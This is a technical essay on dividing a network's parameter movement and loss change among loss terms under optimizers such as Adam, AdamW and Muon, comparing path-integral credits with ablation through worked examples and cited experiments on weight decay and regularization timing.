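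Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AdaTask*, observed this effect in a network with two regression tasks, one with coefficients about ten times as large as the other's. In joint training, the scaled learning rate was close to what the task with large gradients would have had alone. The other task was therefore trained at a lower learning rate than it would have had alone.

To measure which task dominates a parameter, Yang and colleagues compute each task's part of the update with the shared scaling, square it, and keep a running average. A task's dominance is its fraction of the summed averages. Squares can't cancel, so this measure includes the back-and-forth movement that the cumulative share omits. The task with large gradients had a dominance above 80% in almost all shared parameters. Adding random noise to the 1% of parameters that this task dominated most raised its error by up to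 175% and the other task's error by about 3%.

A term can affect Adam's steps even if its own displacement is close to zero. Suppose the main gradient is steadily 1 and the auxiliary gradient fluctuates around 0 with a variance of 99. The average squared gradient is 1 + 99 = 100, so √v̂ is about 10 and the main term moves the parameter by about 0.1η per step. The auxiliary term's contributions largely cancel over a long run, but removing the term would let the main term move the parameter ten times as fast.

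Running a separate Adam for each term, so that each has its own scaling, would change the training instead of measuring it. In the example with gradients of 1 and 9, each term would move the parameter by η, for a total of 2η. When Yang and colleagues used separate averages on their regression tasks, the error of the task with small gradients fell from 0.217 to 0.070, while the other task's rose from 0.011 to 0.042. Loss weights would also stop working as intended. According to *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019), scaling a task's gradients has no effect when each task has its own Adam, because Adam divides the scale out. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* confirmed this on a small two-task problem and found that a shared Adam only partly removes the effect of loss scale.

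### Clipping

Training programs often clip the gradient to prevent very large steps. If the norm of the total gradient G exceeds a threshold c, the program multiplies G by c/‖G‖. Every term's gradient gets the same factor, so the split between terms stays exact as long as the program records that factor.

Suppose the clipping threshold is 1, and the main and auxiliary gradients are at right angles with norms of 1 and 3. Their sum has a norm of √10, or about 3.16, so clipping multiplies it by about 0.32. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the main term's part of the movement has length 0.32η and the auxiliary term's has length 0.95η. Without the auxiliary term, the main gradient isn't clipped, so its part has length η, about three times as long, even though the two gradients are at right angles.

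Removing a term therefore also changes the step size of the other terms under clipping or Adam. An ablation measures this change together with the effect of removing the term's own contribution to the update, unless the researcher retunes the learning rate to compensate.

When a program clips the gradient before passing it to Adam, a clipping factor that stays the same throughout the run scales m̂ and √v̂ equally and cancels out, apart from the influence of ε. Clipping therefore affects each term's part of the update mainly when the factor varies. For instance, if one term causes occasional spikes in the gradient, clipping shrinks every term's contribution at those steps.

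### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks the parameters towards zero during training. If the researcher implements it as a penalty on squared weights, it is an ordinary loss term whose gradient passes through Adam like any other. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, instead applies the decay separately from the gradient:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η s_t m̂_t − ηλθ_t

where λ sets the strength of the decay. The last part doesn't come from any loss term, so the accounts need an extra entry, D_decay = −Σ_t η_t λ θ_t. Leaving it out would make the terms' cumulative shares sum to something other than 1.

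*Gradient-Update Mismatch* represents an optimizer's step as Pa + b, where a is the combined gradient, P is the scaling, and b is everything that doesn't depend on the current gradient, including weight decay and past gradients. The per-term buffers divide the past gradients among the loss terms that produced them, which leaves only weight decay in b.

This entry varies widely with the length of training and the learning rate. With η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps shrinks each weight by about 0.1%. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the same λ, 100,000 steps of decay would shrink a weight by about 95% if no gradient acted on it. In networks with normalisation layers, weight decay also affects how strongly later gradients act, and its own displacement does not include this effect.

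### Keeping the accounts during a run

For Adam with clipping and decoupled weight decay, the program saves a copy of θ_0 and sets every m_k, every D_k and D_decay to zero. At each training step it then does the following:

1. Compute each g_k on the training batch with a separate backward pass, and add them to obtain G.
2. If ‖G‖ exceeds the clipping threshold, multiply G and every g_k by the same factor.
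3. Update each term's buffer: m_k ← β_1 m_k + (1 − β_1) g_k.
4. Let Adam update its own averages from G, and record its scaling s.
5. Add −η s m_k / (1 − β_1^t) to D_k, and add −ηλθ to D_decay, using the value of θ before the update.
6. Check that these additions sum to the actual change in θ, apart from rounding.

After the last step, the program projects each D_k and D_decay onto θ_T − θ_0.

With K loss terms, this takes 2K + 2 extra vectors the length of the parameter vector: a buffer and a displacement for each term, plus one vector for the decay and one for θ_0. For three terms and seven billion parameters, that is eight vectors of 28 gigabytes each, or 224 gigabytes, compared with 56 gigabytes for Adam's two averages. Training only adapters with 40 million parameters reduces the total for the eight vectors to 1.3 gigabytes. Clipping temporarily requires more memory, because the program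 has to hold all the per-term gradients until it has computed ‖G‖.

The program can save this memory by keeping the accounts for only a random sample of parameters. Adam treats each parameter separately after clipping, so a 1% sample needs about 1% of the memory and still gives an estimate of the cumulative shares. Storing only the projections wouldn't work, because the direction of θ_T − θ_0 isn't known until training ends.

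The extra compute is harder to avoid, because exact accounting requires every term's gradient at every step. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, a run with four terms takes about three times the usual compute. Removing each term once would take five runs, including the baseline. Exact accounting therefore uses less compute than ablation, but occasional logging saves much more.

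An estimate that takes less computation uses each term's gradient from only every hundredth step and multiplies its contribution by 100. It doesn't need separate momentum buffers, because a gradient's effects over later steps add up to about one full step if the learning rate η and Adam's scaling s change slowly. At each sampled step, the program adds −100 η s g_k to D_k. These displacements no longer sum exactly to the true movement, and the size of the gap gives some indication of the sampling error.

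### Optimizers that transform whole matrices

Muon, an optimizer increasingly used for language models, doesn't scale each parameter separately. It treats the gradients of a weight matrix as a matrix and transforms them together. A singular value decomposition writes the momentum matrix M as a sum of r separate directions, each with a strength σ_i:

M = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

*Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) explains that Muon keeps the singular directions but sets all their strengths to 1, which also normalises the overall size of the update. The update is therefore proportional to O = Σ_i u_i v_iᵀ. In practice, programs approximate O with a few matrix multiplications instead of computing the decomposition.

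The momentum still splits by term, M = Σ_k M_k, where M_k is term k's buffer. If Muon's transformation of M is held fixed, as Adam's scaling was, the signed share of term k in the update is

(1/r) Σ_i (u_iᵀ M_k v_i) / σ_i

Each fraction in this sum is the share of one direction's strength that comes from term k. Muon's update weights all directions equally, while the signed share of the momentum weights them by σ_i². Suppose the auxiliary term supplies one direction with a strength of 9 and the main term supplies another with a strength of 1. The main term's signed share of the momentum is about 1% (1/82), but its share of the update is half. If both terms instead push in the same direction with the same strengths, the main term's share of the update is 10%, and removing the auxiliary term makes the main term's movement ten times as large, as with Adam.

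When displacements are accumulated over steps, each term's share can also depend on which form of the exact update the researcher chooses. The update can be written as M(MᵀM)^(−1/2) or as (MMᵀ)^(−1/2)M. Applying either fixed factor to every M_k gives parts that sum to O, but the two factors can give different parts. Suppose M is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and two terms contribute off-diagonal entries of 1 and −1 that cancel. These entries can have size 1 after applying the right-hand factor but 1/9 after applying the left-hand one. The signed shares within a single step are the same for both forms.

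Zhou, Cao and colleagues argue that Muon makes strong and weak tasks contribute more equally. Their proof assumes that the strong task's gradient lies mostly in directions with large σ_i and the weak task's mostly in directions with small σ_i. Real gradients may not satisfy this assumption. They also note that Muon can amplify noise by bringing weak, random directions up to the same strength as the rest.

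Models trained with Muon usually need more than one method of splitting the parameter change among loss terms because, according to *AMUSE* (2026), embeddings and classification heads use a standard optimizer such as SGD or AdamW. The program has to apply the method that matches each parameter group's optimizer before combining the displacements. Each group's learning rate affects how much it contributes to a term's overall share.

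*MOON* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the dot product of each loss's gradient with the update Muon applies at every step, and uses it to adjust the loss weights. This dot product estimates how fast each loss is falling, regardless of which terms produced the update. A loss can fall quickly even if its own term moves the parameters only a little, because another term may be moving them in a direction that also reduces it.

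## Can a share of the parameter change be turned into a share of the change in performance?

A short movement of the parameters can change a model's performance more than a long one. To divide a change in performance among the loss terms, a researcher first chooses a measure of performance M, such as the loss on held-out data (examples the model doesn't train on). A small movement u changes M by about ∇M·u. If u is one term's part of an update, this dot product is the term's credit for that step, in the same units as M. *MOON* does the reverse, comparing the whole update with the gradient of each loss.

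### Loss Change Allocation

Lan and colleagues developed this kind of credit for individual parameters. Their method, Loss Change Allocation (LCA), starts from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the change in a function equals the sum of its slopes along a path:

L(θ_T) − L(θ_0) = ∫ ∇L(θ)·dθ

Every path from θ_0 to θ_T gives the same total, but different paths can divide it differently among the parameters. LCA uses the path that the optimizer took, with one straight segment per training step. L is the loss on the entire training set, even though a small batch determines each step. If the slope stays constant during step t, parameter i receives

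A_{t,i} = [∇L(θ_t)]_i × (θ_{t+1} − θ_t)_i

A parameter "helps" if its allocation is negative, meaning its movement lowered the loss, and "hurts" if its allocation is positive. Unlike parameter distance, the allocations for a given run don't depend on the scaling of ReLU layers. Doubling a layer's weights doubles their movement but halves the slope of the loss, so the product stays the same.

In practice, the slope changes during a step. Lan and colleagues therefore replace the starting gradient with a weighted average:

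(1/6) [∇L(start) + 4∇L(midpoint) + ∇L(end)]

This is Simpson's rule, which here is equivalent to the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. They split a step into smaller pieces until the error in its loss change fell below 0.001, and kept the cumulative error below 1%. The allocations sum to the total change in the loss, to within that error.

Without the correction, allocations based only on the starting gradient overstated the total fall in the loss in all nine settings, by between 75% and about 4,250%. In one network, the average error was 0.0046 per step, which added up over 880 steps to about 4.0, or 171% of the true fall. The errors accumulate because the loss tends to curve upwards along the path, so a step usually lowers it by less than the initial slope predicts.

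Lan and colleagues trained a fully connected network and LeNet on handwritten digits, and AllCNN and ResNet-20 on small photographs, each with both SGD and Adam. The networks had between 84,000 and 1.4 million parameters. On average, only 50.2 to 57.8% of the parameters with non-zero allocations helped at a given step, and no fixed group of parameters did most of the helping. *Introducing LCA* (Zhou, Liu and Lan, 2019) reports that even the most consistently helpful parameters in the ResNet helped in only 53% of steps. Much of this happens because parameters oscillate across a minimum, alternately lowering and raising the loss.

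Entire layers can also raise the loss overall. In the ResNet trained with SGD, the movements of the first and last layers did so consistently over ten runs. Freezing the first layer at its initial values prevented this harm, but the other layers then helped less and the final loss was no better. Freezing the last layer improved the final loss. In AllCNN, the last layer also raised the loss, but freezing it made the result worse. Finding that a layer raises the loss therefore suggests where to intervene, but doesn't predict whether the intervention will help.

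LCA splits the change in loss among individual parameters, but there are many other ways to split it. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits it among directions in parameter space, and does this for the loss on single examples. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by the resulting curves identified the skill of carrying a digit, while grouping them by their ordinary loss curves did not.

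### From parameters to loss terms

The same integral also splits by loss term. The following derivation combines it with the per-term updates from the optimizer accounts. Let δ_t be the whole update at step t and u_{k,t} the part from term k, including momentum and any scaling by Adam. Weight decay counts as an additional part, so δ_t = Σ_k u_{k,t}. During the step, the parameters move along the line θ_t + αδ_t as α goes from 0 to 1. The change in M is then

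M(θ_{t+1}) − M(θ_t) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(θ_t + αδ_t)·δ_t dα = Σ_k ∫₀¹ ∇M(θ_t + αδ_t)·u_{k,t} dα

Adding up term k's integrals over the run gives its credit:

C_k = Σ_t ∫₀¹ ∇M(θ_t + αδ_t)·u_{k,t} dα

The credits of all the parts sum exactly to M(θ_T) − M(θ_0).

Two published methods use this identity to divide an update. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) separates the part of an Adam update due to stored momentum from the part due to the current gradient. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) divides AdamW's updates among training examples, with a separate entry for weight decay. Neither divides updates by loss term, but the derivation only requires the parts to sum to the update.

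M doesn't have to be part of the training objective. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) explains, for a similar integral, that the gradients come from the target measure and the training objective determines the path along which to evaluate them. A researcher could calculate one set of credits for the training loss and another for the held-out loss, to find any term that lowers the training loss but raises the held-out loss.

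Each term's credit is a single number per step, so the program can add it to a running total. The program must still keep a momentum buffer for each term, but not the displacement vectors required for cumulative shares. The gradient of M takes the most computation. Simpson's rule uses three gradients per step, and the last is reused as the first of the next step. For the ResNet, which has only 273,000 parameters, computing gradients over the full training set took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one GPU.

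A smaller sample reduces this time, but the sample should be separate from the training batch. The batch's noise affects both the update and the batch's own gradient, so using that gradient for M makes the update look more helpful than it was. Lan and colleagues criticise an earlier measure of parameter importance for this reason.

Some models need more than three gradients per step. Eichin and colleagues divided each step into 10 or 100 intervals. With 10, their reconstruction of a small transformer matched 74.8% of its answers to modular addition problems, and with 100 it matched all of them. For two image classifiers, the match was at least 99.7% with 10 intervals. They also tested a language model with 1.7 billion parameters by simulating one update at each of 37 saved checkpoints. The average loss change was −6.05 × 10⁻⁴, and the scores reproduced it with an average error of 4.5 × 10⁻⁸.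 This test shows that the calculation is accurate for single steps of a large model, but it doesn't cover the thousands of steps between checkpoints.

### Curvature

A one-parameter example shows how the choice of method affects how much credit each loss term gets. Suppose M(x) = 5x², x starts at 1, and two loss terms each lower it by 0.1. Then x ends at 0.8 and M falls from 5 to 3.2, a change of −1.8.

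| Method | Credit for each term | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| First order, using the slope at x = 1 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Path integral | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Removing one term from the step | −0.85 | −1.7 |

The slope of M at x = 1 is 10, so the first-order credit is 10 × (−0.1) = −1.0. The slope falls to 8 by the end of the step and averages 9, so the path-integral credit is −0.9. With one term removed, x would end at 0.9 and M at 4.05, so the step would reduce M by 0.85 less.

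The gaps come from curvature. If the two terms move x by a and b, M changes by

10a + 10b + 5a² + 5b² + 10ab

Each squared part is 0.05, and the mixed part, 10ab, is 0.1. All three reduce the progress because the slope becomes shallower as x approaches zero. First-order credit omits them. The path integral gives each loss term its own squared part and half of the mixed part. Removing a loss term eliminates its squared part and all of the mixed part, which requires both terms.

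Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, encountered this problem when dividing a change in loss among training examples. They could assign the whole change to one example if the step used only that example, but for steps that used several, they found "no obvious way to redistribute the loss change" and used the first-order approximation instead.

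*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. In the example, a term contributes −0.95 if it joins first and −0.85 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is −0.9. The Shapley value and the path integral agree when M is quadratic and the movements are fixed, because both divide the mixed part equally.

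How much curvature matters depends on the model and the step size. In GPT-2, Wang, Mittal and colleagues found relative errors below 10% for the first-order approximation and below 4% for a second-order one. Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between first-order and actual loss changes for single steps of a digit classifier. These results are consistent with Lan and colleagues' much larger errors, because a correlation can be high even if the approximation overstates every improvement by the same factor. Small errors per step can also add up while the actual rises and falls in the loss cancel.

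Ruscio and colleagues fine-tuned small language models to classify sentiment and then news topics, and measured how much the second task raised the loss on the first. They found 19 large increases in a regular sample of steps. First-order credit accounted for most of the increase in 17 of them, and curvature contributed substantially in the other two. In a separate experiment, based on the initial slope, one step should have lowered the old task's loss by 0.13, but the loss rose by 0.29. The path integral attributed +0.31 of this change to stored momentum and −0.02 to the current gradient.

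First-order credits can also have the wrong sign when summed over a run. In one of the fine-tuning runs, the credits for a component of the old task's loss summed to −0.46 over 128 steps, although that component rose by 0.14.

### When one term's movement changes another term's loss

If M is the training objective itself, the terms can overlap even without curvature. When the steps of gradient descent are very small, training approximates continuous movement in which θ changes at a rate of −(g_1 + g_2). The two weighted losses then fall at these rates:

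Loss 1: ‖g_1‖² + g_1·g_2

Loss 2: ‖g_2‖² + g_1·g_2

*Is H&E Image-to-Spatial Transcriptomics Simpler Than It Looks?* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives these rates for models that predict gene activity from images of tissue slides. The two losses measure errors in each slide's average and errors in the variation within a slide. Because g_1·g_2 adds the same amount to both rates, the loss with the larger gradient always falls faster in absolute terms. In the paper's experiments, the within-slide error produced a weaker gradient relative to the size of the error, and giving it more weight improved predictions on held-out slides.

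For the earlier gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1), the table of dot products also gives each term's effect on the two losses:

| Movement due to | Rate of fall in loss 1 | Rate of fall in loss 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term 1 | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| Term 2 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Both | 6 | −1 | 5 |

Each term's movement raises the other term's loss at a rate of 3. We could credit a term with the effect of its own movement on both losses, which gives the row totals, or with the fall in its own loss, which gives the column totals. The two totals are equal here because g_1·g_2 = g_2·g_1. With momentum they can differ, since the movement no longer follows the current gradients.

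A researcher who regards term 2 as an optional addition could instead attribute the whole conflict to it, which would give credits of 9 and −4, also summing to 5. Assigning the cross term to either loss term is therefore a convention, and reporting g_1·g_2 separately avoids the choice. Lookahead affinity, a measure from multi-task learning, estimates such cross-effects by taking a trial step on one task and checking another task's loss.

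Under plain gradient descent, each loss term's first-order credit for a change in a held-out measure M is proportional to −∇M·g_k. There is no cross term to divide between the loss terms at first order, because they interact only through curvature.

### Choosing a measure

The path integral requires a differentiable M, but many measures of performance change in jumps. For example, most small parameter changes leave the number of correct answers on a test the same. A common substitute is the held-out loss on the correct answers, which can improve long before the number of correct answers does. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that changes in the training data measurably changed the loss but shifted exact-match accuracy by only a handful of problems.

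For a model that samples its answers, another substitute is the expected score, which is the average score over all the answers it might give, weighted by their probabilities. It changes smoothly with those probabilities even if each answer is simply right or wrong. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) uses the expected score to attribute a model's correctness to its internal representations. It estimates the gradient with a policy gradient, which weights the gradient of each sampled answer's log-probability by how much better than expected the answer was. The gradient of the expected score with respect to the parameters could serve as ∇M, although estimating it requires sampling many answers throughout training.

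A single loss can also hide opposing changes. In two of Ruscio and colleagues' runs, the old task's total loss fell even though the model assigned less probability to that task's answers as a whole, because the model had become better at choosing between them. Separate credits for these two parts of the loss would show which term caused each change.

The researcher also must choose M before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out for a related method. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this by saving checkpoints and computing approximate credits afterwards. For loss terms, the program would also have to save each term's part of the update at those checkpoints, or enough information to reconstruct it.

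### Credit along one path

Even exact credits describe only the path that training took. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts credit for "actual work done" during training with a counterfactual measure of each example's contribution. The earlier run with one parameter shows how far apart the two can be. With M as the main loss, (θ − 10)², the path integral gives these credits over ten steps:

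| Term | Share of the movement | Credit in M | Share of the fall in M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 90% | −636 | 73% |
| Auxiliary | 10% | −237 | 27% |
| Both | 100% | −873 | 100% |

The auxiliary term's share of the improvement is nearly three times its share of the movement because of when it moved θ. Its early movements, made while the main loss was steep, are credited with a change of −289 in that loss. Its later movements, in the opposite direction and where the slope was much shallower, are credited with +52. The main loss still ends lower without the auxiliary term.

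Calculating the credits more precisely would not change this, since they already sum to the exact fall in M. Wang, Mittal and colleagues' method has the same limitation. It considers what each step would have done with only some of the training examples, but it starts every step from the actual run's parameters. Metagradients, which differentiate M through the whole training run, do include the later effects of a small change in a loss's weight.

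## Why can a term's share differ so much from the effect of removing it?

Three examples with a single parameter x show how much a term's share can differ from the effect of removing it. In each, x changes continuously at a rate equal to minus the total gradient.

### A brief push that decides the outcome

Suppose the main loss is x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has minima at −1 and +1 and a peak at 0. Its gradient is x³ − x. Training starts at x = −0.01, just to the left of the peak. For the first unit of time, an auxiliary term pushes x to the right at a constant rate of 0.05. The term's weight then drops to zero.

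At the start, the main term pushes x to the left at a rate of only 0.01, so the auxiliary term carries x over the peak within 0.22 units of time. After that, the main term also pushes x to the right, and x ends at +1. The auxiliary term supplies 0.05 of the total movement of 1.01, a cumulative share of 5%. Without it, x would move left and end at −1.

| Strength of the auxiliary term | x when the push ends | Final x | Auxiliary term's share |
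|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.027 | −1 | none |
| 0.25 | −0.006 | −1 | −1% |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | +1 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.059 | +1 | 5% |

The outcome flips at about 0.32 of the term's full strength. Above that threshold, the share rises in proportion to the strength, but the end point stays the same. Halving the term's weight would therefore make the term look unimportant, and so would a metagradient, which is zero here.

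A term's share can also differ from the effect of removing it when the change in a loss is divided up instead of the movement. If the performance measure is (x − 1)², it falls from 1.02 to 0 in the full run, and about 10% of that fall is attributed to the auxiliary term by the path integral. Without the term, the measure would rise to 4. The effect of removal also depends on the choice of measure. The two minima of the main loss are equally deep, so an ablation that compared only the final main loss would show no effect.

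Real networks are also sensitive to small changes early in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small changes early in training reliably sent otherwise identical runs towards distinct minima, but this sensitivity diminished rapidly as training went on. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an early perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ can leave a substantial loss barrier between the resulting models. A loss barrier is a rise in the loss along the straight line between two sets of parameters, like the peak at 0 in the example.

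These experiments show that a term's early displacement can be tiny compared with its effect on the final parameters. They don't show that small perturbations usually change a model's quality, because different minima may perform equally well. They also make ablation harder to interpret. Removing any term perturbs the run, so the two runs may end in different minima for reasons that have little to do with the term's purpose. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds helps to separate such differences from the term's typical effect.

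### Terms that oppose each other

Now suppose the two losses are ½(x − 1)² and ½x², and training starts at x = 0. The first term pulls x towards 1 and the second pulls it back towards 0, so x moves at a rate of (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x and settles at 0.5. There the two terms pull equally hard in opposite directions. Although x has stopped, both terms' displacements keep growing:

| Time | x | Moved by first term | Moved by second term | Cumulative shares | Effect of removing second term on x |
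|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | +2.75 | −2.25 | 5.5 and −4.5 | +0.49 |
| 10 | 0.50 | +5.25 | −4.75 | 10.5 and −9.5 | +0.50 |

After the first few units of time, the shares are t + 0.5 and 0.5 − t, so they depend on how long the run continued after x settled. The effect of removing the second term stays at about 0.5, because without that term x would have settled at 1 instead.

Credits for the change in loss grow in the same way. By time 5, the path integral attributes a change of −1.56 in the first term's loss to the first term and +1.19 to the second. By time 10, the credits are −2.81 and +2.44. The net change in that loss is −0.375 both times.

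Weight decay and the loss gradient can cancel in this way. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) considers gradient descent on the loss (a/2)(w − c)² with decay of strength λ. From any starting point, w converges to ac/(a + λ) instead of the minimum at c, provided the steps are small enough and their sizes add up to infinity. The example above has a = c = λ = 1. If the decay strength instead falls in proportion to the learning rate, w can reach c.

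*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar balance in large networks trained with AdamW, where gradient updates increase a weight matrix's norm as fast as weight decay reduces it. The norm stays roughly constant, at a value proportional to √(η/λ), while both processes continue at every step. The weights still change direction, so this equilibrium is less static than the example, but a constant norm can also hide a lot of opposing change. In reinforcement learning, a reward and a KL penalty can balance each other too.

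### Terms that duplicate each other

Suppose instead that both losses are ½(x − 1)² and x again starts at 0. The two gradients are identical, so each term has a cumulative share of 50%. Removing either term leaves the end point at 1, while removing both leaves x at 0. The effects of removing each term alone therefore sum to zero, even though the two terms together account for all of the movement.

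This result assumes that training lasts long enough. At time 0.5, x has reached 0.63 with both terms but only 0.39 with one, so a short ablation would show an effect that disappears with longer training. With Adam, the two runs would barely differ even at the start, because its shared scaling compensates when the total gradient is halved throughout the run.

Partial redundancy is more common than exact duplication. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) tested two regularizers, weight decay and a Gram penalty, on a language model with 162 million parameters. The Gram penalty is a loss term that penalises overlap between the columns of a weight matrix. Each regularizer was active for only the first 320 of 3,200 updates. The table gives the average difference in final validation loss over five matched runs, in nats, the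 unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms.

| Regularizers | Difference from no regularization |
|---|---|
| Gram penalty | −0.0142 |
| Weight decay | −0.0172 |
| Both | −0.0191 |

In a run that uses both regularizers, removing only the Gram penalty raises the loss by 0.0019 nats, and removing only weight decay raises it by 0.0049. These increases sum to 0.0068, about a third of the 0.0191 by which the two regularizers together lower the loss. A researcher who looked only at the two ablations might drop both regularizers and lose the entire improvement.

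The two regularizers probably overlap because both reduce the norms of the weights. Arefin and colleagues split the Gram penalty's gradient into a part that changes the norm and a part that changes only the direction. The first part had nearly the same effect as the full penalty, and the second had little effect.

### Regularization early and late in training

Earlier work in deep learning also suggests that a brief influence can have permanent effects. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares networks with young animals, in which a temporary loss of sensory input can permanently impair a skill. It reports that networks with a sensory deficit early in training did not recover, however much more they were trained.

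Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, applied this idea to weight decay and data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images). Their weight decay is a penalty on squared weights, so it has a gradient to log. Data augmentation has none of its own, because it only changes the examples that the main loss uses. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, usually for 200 epochs, in three experiments:

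- **Early only.** The regularizer was active from the start and stopped at a chosen epoch. Keeping it on beyond about epoch 100 brought no measurable improvement. In All-CNN, stopping at epoch 75 even gave better accuracy than continuing.
- **Late only.** The regularizer started at a chosen epoch and stayed on. Delaying weight decay by 50 epochs raised the test error on CIFAR-10 from about 5% to 7%.
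- **Sliding window.** The regularizer was active for only 50 epochs. Compared with no weight decay, a window starting at epoch 0 raised test accuracy by 1.92 percentage points, one starting at epoch 25 by 1.39 points, and one starting at epoch 50 by 0.24 points.

The effect of data augmentation depended much less on timing. In the sliding-window experiment, it helped by about the same amount throughout training, although in networks without batch normalisation the middle epochs mattered most.

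The final objective doesn't easily explain these results. A run that stopped weight decay at epoch 100 finished on the unregularized loss with an error of about 5%, while a run that started it at epoch 50 finished on the regularized loss with an error of about 7%. The weights also hadn't become stuck, since they kept moving after a late change in regularization even though accuracy hardly changed.

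Measurements from early in training also predicted test accuracy better than those from the end. Golatkar and colleagues tracked the trace of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of curvature related to the size of the loss gradients. The trace's peak during training had a correlation of 0.92 with test accuracy, compared with 0.29 for its final value, so logging only the last epochs would have missed the better predictor.

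The experiments don't fully isolate timing, however. A weight penalty shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate, which fell by 3% per epoch. A 50-epoch window at the start therefore applied about 4.6 times as much total shrinkage as one starting at epoch 50. Results were similar with a learning rate that fell in steps. An experiment with a constant learning rate was inconclusive because the networks had nearly twice the usual test error.

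The learning rate also affects whether early damage is permanent. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the original deficit experiment and then restarted the learning rate, and the network almost caught up with one trained on clean data from the start. At least part of the apparent permanence may therefore come from a learning rate that had fallen too low for the network to recover. This can't be the whole explanation for every network, since *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks without nonlinearities and reports that the effects grow with depth.

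Arefin and colleagues tested timing more cleanly by applying weight decay to language models in windows of equal length and strength. The learning rate was also constant throughout these windows, so each one multiplied the existing weights by the same factor. In the 162-million-parameter model, windows starting at 0% and 20% of training lowered the final loss by 0.0177 and 0.0241 nats, while one starting at 60% raised it by 0.0063. The late window also raised the final loss in models with 405 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Most of these comparisons use a single seed, but the pattern is the same at all three sizes.

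The length of the window matters as well. With decay always starting at the beginning and a constant strength of 0.3, the final loss differed from that of a run without decay by these amounts:

| Share of training with decay | 162 million parameters | 405 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.0177 | −0.0249 |
| 20% | −0.0302 | −0.0352 |
| 50% | −0.0374 | −0.0283 |
| 75% | −0.0140 | +0.0112 |
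| 100% | +0.0279 | +0.0880 |

An ordinary ablation would compare only the last row with no decay, and decay at this strength would appear harmful. That is correct for decay throughout the run, but it hides a benefit that, in the smaller model, is larger than the harm. Like a cumulative share, the effect of removing a term combines the term's early and late effects.

### Weight decay and the effective learning rate

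Weight decay can have a large effect even if its gradient does nothing to the model's predictions. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, points out that multiplying the weights before such a layer by a positive number α doesn't change the network's output. The loss is therefore the same at every scale:

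L(αw) = L(w)

Differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives

∇L(w)·w = 0

The gradient of the loss is therefore at right angles to the weights. The gradient of the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is λw, which is parallel to the weights, so the cosine between the two gradients is zero. A small step along the penalty's gradient doesn't change the loss, so first-order credit for the penalty is zero at every step. This holds for the training loss and for any other measure of the network's predictions.

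The path integral adds very little to weight decay's share. The weights turn slightly during a step, so the gradient later in the step is no longer exactly perpendicular to the starting weights. If the slope along the step is roughly constant, weight decay's share of the step's change in loss is ηλ/2, which is one part in 40,000 for a learning rate η of 0.1 and a decay strength λ of 0.0005.

Yet the decay changes how far every later step turns the weights. Halving w doubles the gradient of the loss, because the same change in w is larger relative to its length. With plain gradient descent, the step is then twice as long and the weights are half as long, so the step turns them about four times as far. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖². Adam largely removes the change in gradient size, so its effective learning rate is η/‖w‖.

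Suppose, for example, that the weights have norm 1 and every gradient step has length 0.1, at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step adds 0.01 to the squared norm. After 300 steps without weight decay, the norm has grown to 2, and a step of 0.1 turns the weights only half as far as it did at the start. With λ = 0.05, decay shortens the weights by 0.5% per step, which almost exactly cancels the growth and keeps the norm at 1. Decay moves the weights by 0.005 per step, a twentieth of the gradient step. Its signed share of the update is about 0.25%, but removing it would halve the effective learning rate by step 300.

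Experiments that change the learning rate to imitate weight decay support this explanation. In *Norm matters* (2018), networks were trained without weight decay, but with the learning rate corrected to give the same effective step sizes as with it. Throughout training, their accuracy was similar to that of networks with weight decay. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective learning rate without weight decay fell by a factor of 10 over the first 50 epochs, beyond any scheduled reduction. The schedule of effective learning rates explained nearly all of weight decay's benefit for generalisation in networks with batch normalisation.

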